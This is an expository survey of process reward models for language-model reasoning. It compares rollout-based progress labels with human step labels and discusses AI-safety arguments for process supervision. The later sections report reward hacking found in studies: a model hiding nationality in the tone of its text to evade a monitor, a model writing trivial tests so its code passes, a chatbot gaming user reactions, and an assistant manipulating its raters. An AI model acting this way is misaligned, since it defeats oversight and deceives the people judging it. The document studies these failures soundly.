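1. The prover writes a set of solutions to problems with known answers.
2. From each partial solution, it writes about 20 rollouts, which give an ordinary soft label.
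3. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learns to predict the labels of more than 300,000 partial solutions.
4. The differences between successive predictions give the advantages. For a prover with K attempts, the formula above first converts the predictions.

A PAV differs from earlier rollout-labelled PRMs in which model writes the rollouts and in the subtraction at the end. The team also found that when the total number of rollouts was small, it was better to cover more solutions, and when it was large, to sample more rollouts from each partial solution.

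On MATH, beam search with PAVs was more than 8 per cent more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. The two methods differed in both the reward model and the kind of search. When the 9-billion-parameter model's PAV was used only to choose among complete solutions, the gain over the ORM was about 4 per cent. Using beam search for both is a fairer way to compare progress with value, and beam search with PAVs was about eight times as efficient as beam search by value alone.

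In reinforcement learning, PAVs raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent over training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy in a fifth to a sixth of the training iterations. That count excludes the rollouts used to train the PAV. The team attributes the gain to exploration, because outcome rewards discourage every step of a failed solution, while a PAV can still reward the steps that made progress. With beam search, the trained policy solved within 16 or 32 samples many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

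### Whether this concedes that the labels are outcome supervision

All of these numbers come from checking final answers. A critic can therefore say that a PAV is outcome supervision spread over the steps, and that its defenders no longer claim to supervise the reasoning. The defenders largely accept this description. Setlur and colleagues say that process rewards should maximise correct outcomes indirectly. Yu and colleagues call their model an "outcome-supervised value model", and argue that outcome supervision is better than process supervision for guiding a search. Human judgements of correctness cover only the steps already written, and asking people to judge whether each step is also helpful would take even more work.

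On this view, a step reward is meant to help the model reach the right answer. Someone who needs that answer is better served by an incorrect step that leads to it than by a correct step that doesn't. This argument is convincing when only the answer matters and a program can check it, but it doesn't help a reader who intends to rely on the steps themselves.

The reply is strongest for tasks whose steps are neither correct nor incorrect. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies progress rewards to agents, which are language models that act in an environment such as a website. An agent can click the wrong button and lose almost nothing by pressing "back", and it may have to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Neither action is true or false, so *AgentPRM* evaluates each action by its chance of leading to the goal and by how much it changes that chance. The reward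 model learns to predict both the value after each action and the difference between successive values.

AgentPRM completed 76.0 per cent of tasks in a simulated online shop with a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest beam search. An ORM reached 57.0 per cent, and a model trained on value alone reached 54.5 per cent. The scores were much closer on grade-school mathematics, at 73.4, 72.9 and 71.2 per cent respectively. Removing the progress term lowered performance on the agent tasks. The shop test had only 100 tasks, but a 19-point lead is too large to attribute to chance alone.

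### Later tests of progress rewards

Recent reasoning models write long solutions in which they try an approach, abandon it and try another. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures progress over whole attempts instead of single steps. To measure the value at a given point, the researchers tell the model that its time is up and check how often it then answers correctly. An attempt that raises this rate earns a reward even if it contains mistakes, because a failed attempt can show the model what to avoid.

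They compared this with GRPO, a common algorithm that rewards only final answers and gives every part of a solution the same credit. Across five mathematics tests, GRPO raised the average score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 44.9 to 46.0 per cent, and the progress reward raised it to 47.1. A second model, which had already had reinforcement learning, went from 54.5 to 55.0 with GRPO and to 55.9 with the progress reward. The progress reward's gains were two to three times GRPO's, but its final scores were only about one point higher. It also made the models use text about 1.5 times as efficiently.

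Progress rewards are supposed to help most on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle where ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a centre and the model has to find the one that reaches a given end point. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model never solved it, and training with progress rewards left its success rate at zero. The rewards did provide a signal, since about half or more of the steps had a non-zero advantage under provers built from two models that solved 65 and 85 per cent of the puzzles. But the policy often degenerated into repeating characters or words.

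Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers failed the second condition in Setlur and colleagues' theorem because they were too poorly aligned with the policy. The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four attempts, and if all puzzles were equally hard, four attempts with a 65 per cent chance each would produce at least one success more than 98 per cent of the time. An implementation error is also possible, because the team had to write its own code when no official version was available. However, the same code worked on a smaller puzzle that the base model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time. Adding medium-sized puzzles to the training data and rewarding only final answers solved the large puzzle.

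Estimating progress with rollouts also takes a lot of computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, divided each solution into six segments and rewarded each segment by the change in the success rate of four rollouts. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this progress reward was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with GRPO on final answers. But the rollouts made up 91 per cent of all the text generated. When both models were trained with the same amount of generated text, the final-answer model received 584 updates and the progress-reward model only 50, and the progress-reward model was 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate. Using one rollout instead of four reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

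That experiment measured the policy's own progress with new rollouts at every update. A PAV uses a separate prover and needs its rollouts only once, before training starts, so the result does not directly apply to PAVs. It does show that a method can do better than another at an equal number of iterations and still do worse once the computation for its rollouts is counted. The PAV's efficiency in reinforcement learning was also measured at equal iterations.

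*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents, questions whether to reward progress at all. It argues that automatic checks detect bad moves well but certify progress poorly, and that developers should use them mainly to penalise bad moves. It still allows progress rewards on tasks where the untrained policy sometimes gets part of the way.

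## The view that a step is right or wrong whatever comes after it

A student who reads a worked solution to learn the method needs every line to be correct, including lines where a mistake wouldn't change the final answer. Uesato and colleagues measured trace error partly for this reason. A program can discard solutions with wrong answers, but it can't easily detect wrong reasoning that leads to a right answer. Proofs make the need for correct steps more obvious. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models mostly on olympiad problems that have no short final answer. Rollout labels need a reference answer, so they aren't available for such problems.

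On this view, whether a step is correct depends only on the step itself and what comes before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines an erroneous step as one whose conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, requires each step to follow from earlier steps, stated assumptions or standard results whose conditions hold. Neither definition refers to later steps or to the model that might write them.

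The definitions are harder to apply after a solution goes wrong. In the cookie solution that treats a dozen as ten, the last line, "80 ÷ 16 = 5 each", is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids this problem by labelling the whole partial solution, which stays incorrect from the first error onwards, so a labeller can stop there.

### Two sets of human labels

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. To make the most of a small budget, the team chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and used three solutions to each. After quality control, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels remained. At first the team also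 asked annotators to rewrite the wrong step, but found that task too hard to specify.

PRM800K, the data set of Lightman and colleagues, is about 80 times as large. Labellers marked each step of a solution to a MATH problem as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. One problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps of the solution restate the task and propose factoring both numbers, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third step equates 200,000 with $2^5 \cdot 10^4$, which is 320,000. The labeller marked it negative and stopped labelling.

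The team concentrated this effort on "convincing" wrong solutions, which its current PRM scored highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between them. In this main phase, only 13 per cent of the solutions were correct, although 74 per cent of the labelled steps were. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

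### Process and outcome supervision on MATH

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used these labels in what was then the largest comparison of the two kinds of supervision. A model built on GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, an ORM for 72.4 per cent and majority voting for 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9 per cent, the ORM 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent.

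The two reward models differed in more than their supervision. The ORM had learned from over ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM's were mostly hard cases. Marking by final answer had also taught the ORM to approve solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Repeating the experiment with human labels would have cost too much, so the team used its large PRM to label solutions for much smaller reward models. These all learned from the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

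| Supervision | Label |
|---|---|
| Process, from the large PRM | A label for each step, up to the first one that the large PRM rejects |
| Outcome, from the large PRM | "Correct" only if the large PRM accepts every step |
| Outcome, from the final answer | "Correct" if the final answer matches |

The outcome labels from the large PRM penalise wrong reasoning but don't locate it. Comparing them with final-answer labels therefore isolates the harm done by right answers with wrong reasoning, and comparing them with process labels isolates the benefit of locating the mistake. Both effects were present, since the large PRM's outcome labels did better than final-answer labels, and process supervision did best with any number of training solutions from 1 to 200 per problem.

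Uesato and colleagues had found almost no difference on GSM8K, where 14.1 per cent of final answers were wrong when solutions were chosen with a PRM and 14.8 per cent with an ORM. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to scale. In their own small experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better only with more labels.

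These results are good evidence that locating mistakes helps, but rollout labels also locate mistakes, and none of the reward models in the experiment was trained on rollout labels. The tests also scored only final answers. The comparison therefore does not show whether the supervisor has to judge the step itself.

### Correctness and value

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that PRMs they had trained on a large set of rollout labels were worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on PRM800K. They attributed this to confusing two tasks. A PRM should evaluate the current step, whose correctness is already settled, whereas a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed. Rollouts provide training data for a value model, but developers were calling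 the result a PRM.

Two invented examples show how far the two quantities can diverge. One problem asks for the largest prime factor of $2^{22}+1$, and a solution begins:

$$2^{22}+1 = 4\cdot 32^4+1.$$

The line is true, since $32^4 = 2^{20}$. It is also useful to anyone who knows that $4a^4+1 = (2a^2+2a+1)(2a^2-2a+1)$. With $a = 32$, this gives 2113 × 1985, and the answer is 2113. A completer that can't apply the identity tries small divisors, makes mistakes and fails in all eight rollouts.

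The other problem asks for the average of 12, 15, 18 and 23. A solution begins "12 + 15 + 18 + 23 = 78", but the sum is 68. A weak completer copies the 78 and answers 19.5. A stronger one adds the numbers again, writes "68 ÷ 4 = 17" without mentioning the mistake, and gets the right answer.

| Line | Is it true? | Soft label, weak completer | Soft label, strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{22}+1 = 4\cdot 32^4+1$ | Yes | 0 | 1 |
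| 12 + 15 + 18 + 23 = 78 | No | 0 | 1 |

Each completer gives the true line and the false line the same label. Replacing the completer changes both labels, even though the lines stay the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* calls these cases false negatives (a correct step with a low label) and false positives (an incorrect step with a high label). These terms fit only if the label is meant to measure correctness. All four labels in the table are accurate as estimates of value.

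Running more rollouts does little to prevent correct steps from being labelled wrong on very hard problems. Lightman and colleagues' PRM recognised a valid solution to a trigonometry problem that the generator solved only 0.1 per cent of the time. If a correct first step left that chance unchanged, eight rollouts by the generator would all fail 99.2 per cent of the time, and the step would then get the hard label 0. Even 100 rollouts would all fail 90 per cent of the time.

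The distinction also affects how developers should use the labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels blur the difference between correct and incorrect steps, because many correct steps get labels well below 1. At first their hard and soft labels performed about equally well. They then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and a language model prompted to check each step agreed on where the error was. On this cleaner data, hard labels did substantially better. They suggest that noise had hidden the difference, which may partly explain why other comparisons of hard and soft labels disagree.

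Combining step scores into one score for a solution raises a similar problem. Lightman and colleagues could multiply their scores because each was the probability that a step is correct. Values don't multiply in this way, because the value after the first step already includes the risk of failing at the second. Suppose that a value model scores two solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Scores after each step | Product | Minimum | Last score |
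|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual approach, correct | 0.20, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Usual approach, mistake at the end | 0.80, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The product and the minimum both rank the wrong solution higher, because the correct one looked unlikely to succeed at the start. Only the last score ranks the correct one higher. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge. But a developer who uses only the last score is using the PRM as an ORM, and Zhang and colleagues note that this departs from its original purpose.

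Recent papers still use the name "process reward model" for models of either step correctness or the probability of eventual success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses step correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), published the same month, defines a step's quality as the probability of eventual success, because a search has to score a partial solution before it is finished. Pandit and colleagues criticize PRMs in general because, in their view, these models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer.

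### Models that score both

If correctness and value are different quantities, a reward model might do better by estimating each separately. BiRM, the model in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, has one output for each. The design follows A\*, a route-finding algorithm that ranks a partial route by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. BiRM scores a partial solution as

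$$f = g + \beta h,$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the estimated value and $\beta$ sets the weight on value. The correctness labels came from the language model DeepSeek-V3 acting as judge, and the value labels from eight rollouts per step.

BiRM chose among 512 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and picked a correct answer 63.4 per cent of the time. A PRM trained only on correctness reached 58.4 per cent, and one trained on rollout labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, reached 60.4. BiRM also did best with solutions from two other models, beating the better of these two PRMs by 2.0 and 3.2 points. In a separate test, the correctness model was better at detecting early errors and the value model at detecting late ones. One would expect this if completers recover more easily from a mistake when most of the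 solution is still to come.

In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from existing data. They trained one reward model on PRM800K, counting neutral steps as correct, and another on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels. Both models then scored the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, and a new model with two outputs learned to predict both scores. Its final score is the product of its two outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems when each method chose from 64 solutions per problem.

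| Model writing the solutions | Majority voting | Correctness model | Value model | Product of the two models | DuaShepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 55.6 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.0 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 |

With Mistral's solutions, the correctness and value models did equally well alone, and DuaShepherd beat them by 5.4 points, or 27 problems. With solutions from the strongest model, DuaShepherd beat the value model by only 0.4 points, and majority voting beat every reward model. Wu and colleagues suspect that their training solutions, which came from older models, differed too much from the new ones.

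The value and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.71 on correct solutions but only 0.39 on incorrect ones, so they disagree most on incorrect solutions, where a second score is useful. When either model chose a wrong solution, the other model's score for it was often near zero, so multiplying the scores rules out many of these mistakes. Wu and colleagues justify the product by the chain rule of probability, but that rule requires the chance of success *given that the steps are correct*. Rollouts measure the chance of success whether or not the steps are correct, so the product is better understood as a heuristic that worked.

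These gains support the claim that correctness and value carry different information. Using value as well as correctness helped find right answers, which is evidence against relying on correctness alone.

### How far human labels look ahead

Human labels don't measure correctness alone either. Uesato and colleagues told annotators that a step was a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution afterwards without undoing it. The second condition depends on what can follow the step. An annotator following these instructions would have to mark the dead-end opening 10 + 10 = 20 in the Game of 24 as a mistake, even though the equation is true. A good value model would also give it a low score.

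The condition still differs from a rollout because an annotator judges whether a correct continuation exists, regardless of whether any model can find it. The wording about undoing the step also means that a step gets no credit for being repaired later. For example, "12 + 15 + 18 + 23 = 78" is still a mistake even if every completer adds the numbers again and gets 68.

The PRM800K instructions also asked labellers to consider where a step led. Labellers had to reject a step that led to an immediately obvious dead end or sent the solution in circles. They also had to reject a true step if checking it needed pencil and paper. But a sensible attempt could get the highest label even if the approach later failed, because the developers wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. Monte Carlo rollouts would give the same step a low label if the completer persisted with the failing approach.

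One example in the instructions solves $x^2+x=0$. One step assumes that x is nonzero and divides both sides by it to get $x+1=0$. That step is acceptable because it is true. The mistake is in the next line, "x = −1", which omits the solution $x=0$. A completer that often omits that solution after dividing would give the true step a low soft label.

Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, so their PRM's scores depend little on whether a step makes progress. Counting neutral steps as negative lowered the result on MATH from 78.2 to 77.4 per cent. Final answers still influenced the data, because the team used them to select convincing wrong solutions and showed labellers the correct answer to each problem. The team withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method.

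### Cost, disagreement and steps that people cannot judge

Checking steps takes much longer as problems get harder. PRM800K's instructions allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues had mathematically trained annotators grade 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, all written by leading models of 2025. The work included three rounds of review and took more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step.

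Many people can't reliably find the first mistake in a solution, even on grade-school problems. Uesato and colleagues admitted 21 of 91 candidates after a test of four solutions, then discarded the training labels from four of the 21, who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed 92 per cent of the time on where the first mistake was. The model usually got these problems wrong, though, and a solution with a wrong answer often contains an obvious mistake.

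On solutions with correct answers, annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time about whether the reasoning was sound. Most of these solutions were sound, however, so two people could agree often by approving almost everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For one of the best systems, trace error was 0.5 per cent if both annotators had to find a mistake and 6.5 per cent if one was enough. One annotator rejected a solution that the researchers considered correct because it had a blank line before the final answer. Human labels are therefore least reliable on right answers with wrong reasoning, the case that matters most to this view.

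People also need to agree on what counts as a step and how much justification it requires. *OPV* (2025) lets expert annotators mark a range of steps, because some errors can't be assigned to a single step. Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a step that relies on an unproved claim, even if the claim is true. A tutor might accept the same step from a student. These conventions make correctness less absolute than the view suggests, but the labels still don't depend on how well a particular model continues the solution.

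In some fields, people may not be able to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. They suggest that training, expert advice or help from AI systems could extend what people can supervise. *AdvancedMathBench* already gives its annotators error analyses written by language models, but instructs them not to trust the analyses by default.

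## The view that what matters is whether outcomes shape the reward

Even if rollout labels agreed with an expert's judgement on every step in a large collection of solutions, researchers who come to process supervision from AI safety would still have a reason to reject the labels. During training, a policy writes steps that nobody has seen before, and it learns to write more of whichever ones earn a reward. These researchers are therefore concerned with what can raise a step's reward. If the step's consequences can raise it, the policy may learn steps that succeed for reasons no person has understood or would accept.

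### Ought's spectrum

Ought defined the two ends of its spectrum by how developers build and improve a system. A process-based system divides a task into parts that people understand, and people supervise the reasoning in each part. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve a final result. Ought expected most systems to fall somewhere in between, and gave these examples:

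| System | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Adjusts everything to raise users' ratings | Asks set questions about each result, but weights the answers to fit users' ratings | Asks set questions about each result, such as whether its author is an expert |
| Question answering | Trains one network to turn questions into answers | Imitates people at most stages, but learns whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers | Imitates people at every stage |
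| Business adviser | Learns decisions that turned out well | Uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose among actions that look equally good in advance | Learns decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance |

In the business adviser's middle case, the predictor only chooses among actions that a person has already approved, unlike a rollout-labelled PRM used alone. DuaShepherd, which multiplies a correctness score by a value score, comes closer to the middle case, but a high value score can still make up for doubtful correctness. A step that scores 0.5 for correctness and 0.95 for value gets 0.475, while a step that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for value gets only 0.45.

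Ought's safety argument is that nobody can write down a measure that covers every side effect people would dislike if they understood it, so developers use substitutes that don't fully separate what seems good from what is good. A capable enough system will eventually game such a substitute, for example by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution, if that is the easier way to a high score. Ought also wanted AI to help with tasks such as policy and long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to train on, so rollout labels can't help there either.

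The essay made these predictions without reporting any experiments. Ought also conceded that training a whole system on its results almost always improves it on any single metric. A reader of the essay's forum version doubted that process-based systems would last, because their maintainers would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The move from human labels to rollouts is a small example of that pressure, although the cost of human labels was also a reason for it.

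### Tampering and human endorsement

Uesato and colleagues make a more exact argument that rating each action separately removes the reward for influencing the raters. Their concern is tampering, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. In their example, an assistant deals with the same users repeatedly. If training rewards the users' total satisfaction, the assistant may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

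Rating each reply separately removes that incentive. Suppose an honest first reply is rated 0.8 and the next nine replies are rated 0.6 each. A manipulative first reply is rated only 0.5, but it leaves the user so easy to please that the next nine are rated 0.9 each. Training on the total favours manipulation, 8.6 to 6.2, but training on each reply's own rating favours the honest first reply, 0.8 to 0.5.

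A developer could instead watch for tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for detectable tampering, and it is hard to tell whether a system has gradually changed what its users want.

Another benefit of process supervision is that people have approved of the reasoning. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results of Lightman and colleagues, OpenAI claimed that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". OpenAI expected such reasoning to be easier to interpret, and warned that outcome supervision may reward a bad process. It also reported that the "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, was negative because the safer method performed better.

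The evidence was narrower than the claim, because the published results came from choosing among finished solutions and did not show what a policy would write after training on such rewards. OpenAI also said that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics. In any case, the endorsement came from the people who labelled the steps, whom rollouts replace.

### Approval without consequences

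Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and all the rewards after it (leaving aside any discount for delay):

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T.$$

MONA credits the step with two amounts that do not depend on later steps:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

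The immediate reward $r^I$ is for what the step itself achieves. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the task's prospects. A policy can still learn long plans this way, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

Human step labels don't provide this protection by themselves. If training adds up the rewards for all the steps, an early step still earns credit for a later one that fools the labeller. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their reinforcement learning with a PRM by treating each step as a separate episode. This precaution doesn't help with rollout labels, because each label is the success rate of the continuations from that step and so already depends on what happens after the step.

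Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert policy, the best policy under MONA scores at least as well as the expert on the original task. If the completer is the expert, this approval is what a soft label estimates, so a policy that always takes the step with the highest true success rate will score at least as well as the completer. If the outcome measure has a loophole, part of the improvement can come from exploiting it.

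An experiment with simulated loan applications tested almost exactly this. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for one nationality and doubtfully for another. With MONA and the same rewards, it reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

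The team then replaced the overseer's approval with rollouts. A frozen copy of the model completed each task from the rewritten application, and the resulting decision determined the approval. The model in training again learned hidden signalling, conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to it. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decision. Freezing the completer, as *Math-Shepherd* did, therefore does not remove the problem, because a policy can learn to influence a frozen model.

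This two-step task shows that rollout labels can cause such behaviour even when training looks only one step ahead. The researchers designed the task to contain a loophole, so it does not show how often these labels would cause the behaviour elsewhere.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval. Near the safe end, an overseer predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. Near the other end, an AI system completes the task in a simulator, and the result determines the approval. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rollout labels for mathematics belong at that end because a written solution consists only of text, so sampling more text simulates it perfectly.

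### A fixed answer and a satisfied user

By construction, anything a step does to raise measured success also raises its label. How much this matters depends on what a step can affect. The first example is the earlier problem of finding the largest prime factor of $2^{22}+1$, which is 2113. In the second, an assistant helps a user learn economics and receives a satisfaction rating after a month. On the first day, the assistant can recommend a demanding textbook or falsely claim that short summaries teach just as much. The labels below are invented and assume eight rollouts each, with a simulated user in the second task.

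| Task | First step | Soft label | Would a careful reviewer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | $2^{22}+1 = 4\cdot 32^4+1$ | 0.50 | Yes |
| Mathematics | "The answer is 2113", with no reasons | 1.00 | No |
| Mathematics | "The answer is 397", with no reasons | 0.00 | No |
| Assistant | Recommends the textbook | 0.625 | Yes |
| Assistant | Claims that summaries teach as much | 0.875 | No |

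In both tasks, the highest label goes to a step that the reviewer would reject. But in the mathematics problem, the step gets that label because it leads to the correct number. Asserting a wrong number gets no credit, however confident the wording, because the reference answer was fixed before training and no step can change it.

The assistant can earn a high label without doing its job. Suppose that the user learns economics in four of the eight textbook rollouts, and that one of the other four users is satisfied anyway. That makes five successes. After the false claim, only one user in eight learns economics, but six of the other seven are satisfied because they now expect less. In general, if $g$ is the chance of a good result and $f$ is the chance that a bad result still counts as a success, the label averages

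$$g + (1-g)f,$$

assuming that every good result counts. In mathematics with a unique, correctly recorded answer, $f$ is zero after every step. The assistant can raise $f$ by changing the person who gives the rating.

The best reply on behalf of rollout labels is that a mathematics problem has no judge to influence and nothing that happens after the answer affects the reward, so there is no danger of tampering for human labels to prevent. Rollouts do give up human endorsement of the reasoning. For example, "The answer is 2113" gets a perfect label, although a labeller following the PRM800K instructions would have had to reject it as too hard to check without pencil and paper.

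A policy can still exploit mistakes in a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, but a PRM trained on human labels makes mistakes too. The reply also fits with Uesato and colleagues, who expected process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. They advised using outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise.

The reply depends on the answer being fixed, so it does not extend to every technical task. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests.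 MONA produced a lower reward and better code. Rollout labels would have favoured the simple tests, because code written to pass them succeeds more often.

Meta has trained a chatbot on predicted user satisfaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a large one. In a live test, the version with the large weight received 28 per cent more hearts than the version with none but scored lower on the team's own measures of helpfulness and safety. Too much training on the prediction also led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

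The prediction was of the immediate reaction to a single reply, so it was not a rollout label. Rating replies one at a time did not prevent the gaming. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has the same limit, since it does not stop a model from flattering its judge within a single step. Rollouts would also take into account each reply's effects on later ones.

### Simulated users and agents with tools

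*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses rollouts to train an assistant to ask useful questions instead of answering a vague request at once. To score a reply, the researchers let the conversation continue with a language model playing the user, then scored the result for task success, brevity and a model judge's opinion of qualities such as engagement. The reply's reward is the average score over these simulated conversations. This makes it a soft label, but one that measures more than task success and depends partly on a judge's opinion.

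On a document-editing task, the judge's score for interactivity was 62 per cent for a model prompted to ask questions and 92 per cent for the best trained version. Similarity to the target document rose only from 35.0 to 36.8 per cent. The gain in interactivity may reflect better conversation, a better ability to please judges, or both. In a separate study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent. The time saved is the more convincing result, since flattery would not obviously make anyone finish sooner. *CollabLLM* reports no manipulation, but the reward would not penalize a reply that made the simulated user easier to please.

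Most rollout labels for agents have come from simulated environments where a program checks whether the agent reached the goal. *AgentRM* (2025) trained a reward model on values from search trees in three such environments, including an online shop. *TSR* (2026) scores an agent's possible actions by playing each attempt to the end and using only the final task reward. With these scores and beam search, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 82.9 per cent in the simulated shop, 9.6 points above best-of-N. The reply from mathematics still applies as long as the program's check is sound and the agent cannot alter it.

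In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained an agent to do household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each action's label was the average result of all recorded attempts that took that action in the same situation. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 64.9 to 88.1 per cent. In one run, however, success peaked at 82 per cent and then fell to 70 while the PRM's score kept rising, because the policy had learned to exploit errors in the PRM. This was not tampering, since the policy had not interfered with the game's own check. But Choudhury found no reliable way to notice the problem without measuring success directly, which is difficult at scale.

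Outside a simulator, an agent can affect much more. It can message the people who will judge its work or change the files that a test will read, and if either raises measured success, the label for that action goes up. Rollouts are also hard to collect there. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file to try eight continuations from the same point. A developer can instead sample continuations in a simulator, which has a safety benefit because the policy gains nothing from exploiting real-world features that the simulator lacks.

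Oh and colleagues avoid rollouts altogether. They compare how likely an action is under a model after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, with how likely it was under the model before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They prove that for an optimally trained model,

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. The score needs no step labels, but it is an advantage under whatever reward the model was trained on. If that reward came from outcomes, the score depends on outcomes too.

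### The cost of excluding outcomes

Approval that ignores consequences rules out good surprises as well as bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance. They therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited and expect developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges that the method reduces performance, and adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval, though it would have much less room to do so.

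Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expects a far greater loss of capability. In one example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. An auditor would have to recognise this as the one useful proposal among perhaps a million similar ones, and could hardly do that without redoing much of the project. Byrnes agrees that the method stops training from rewarding harmful actions whose consequences happen to look good. But he doubts that such a system could achieve anything significant, and he expects it to learn to write proposals that look better than they are. His forecasts are about a type of AI that learns more like a human brain, and he warns that they may not apply to language models.

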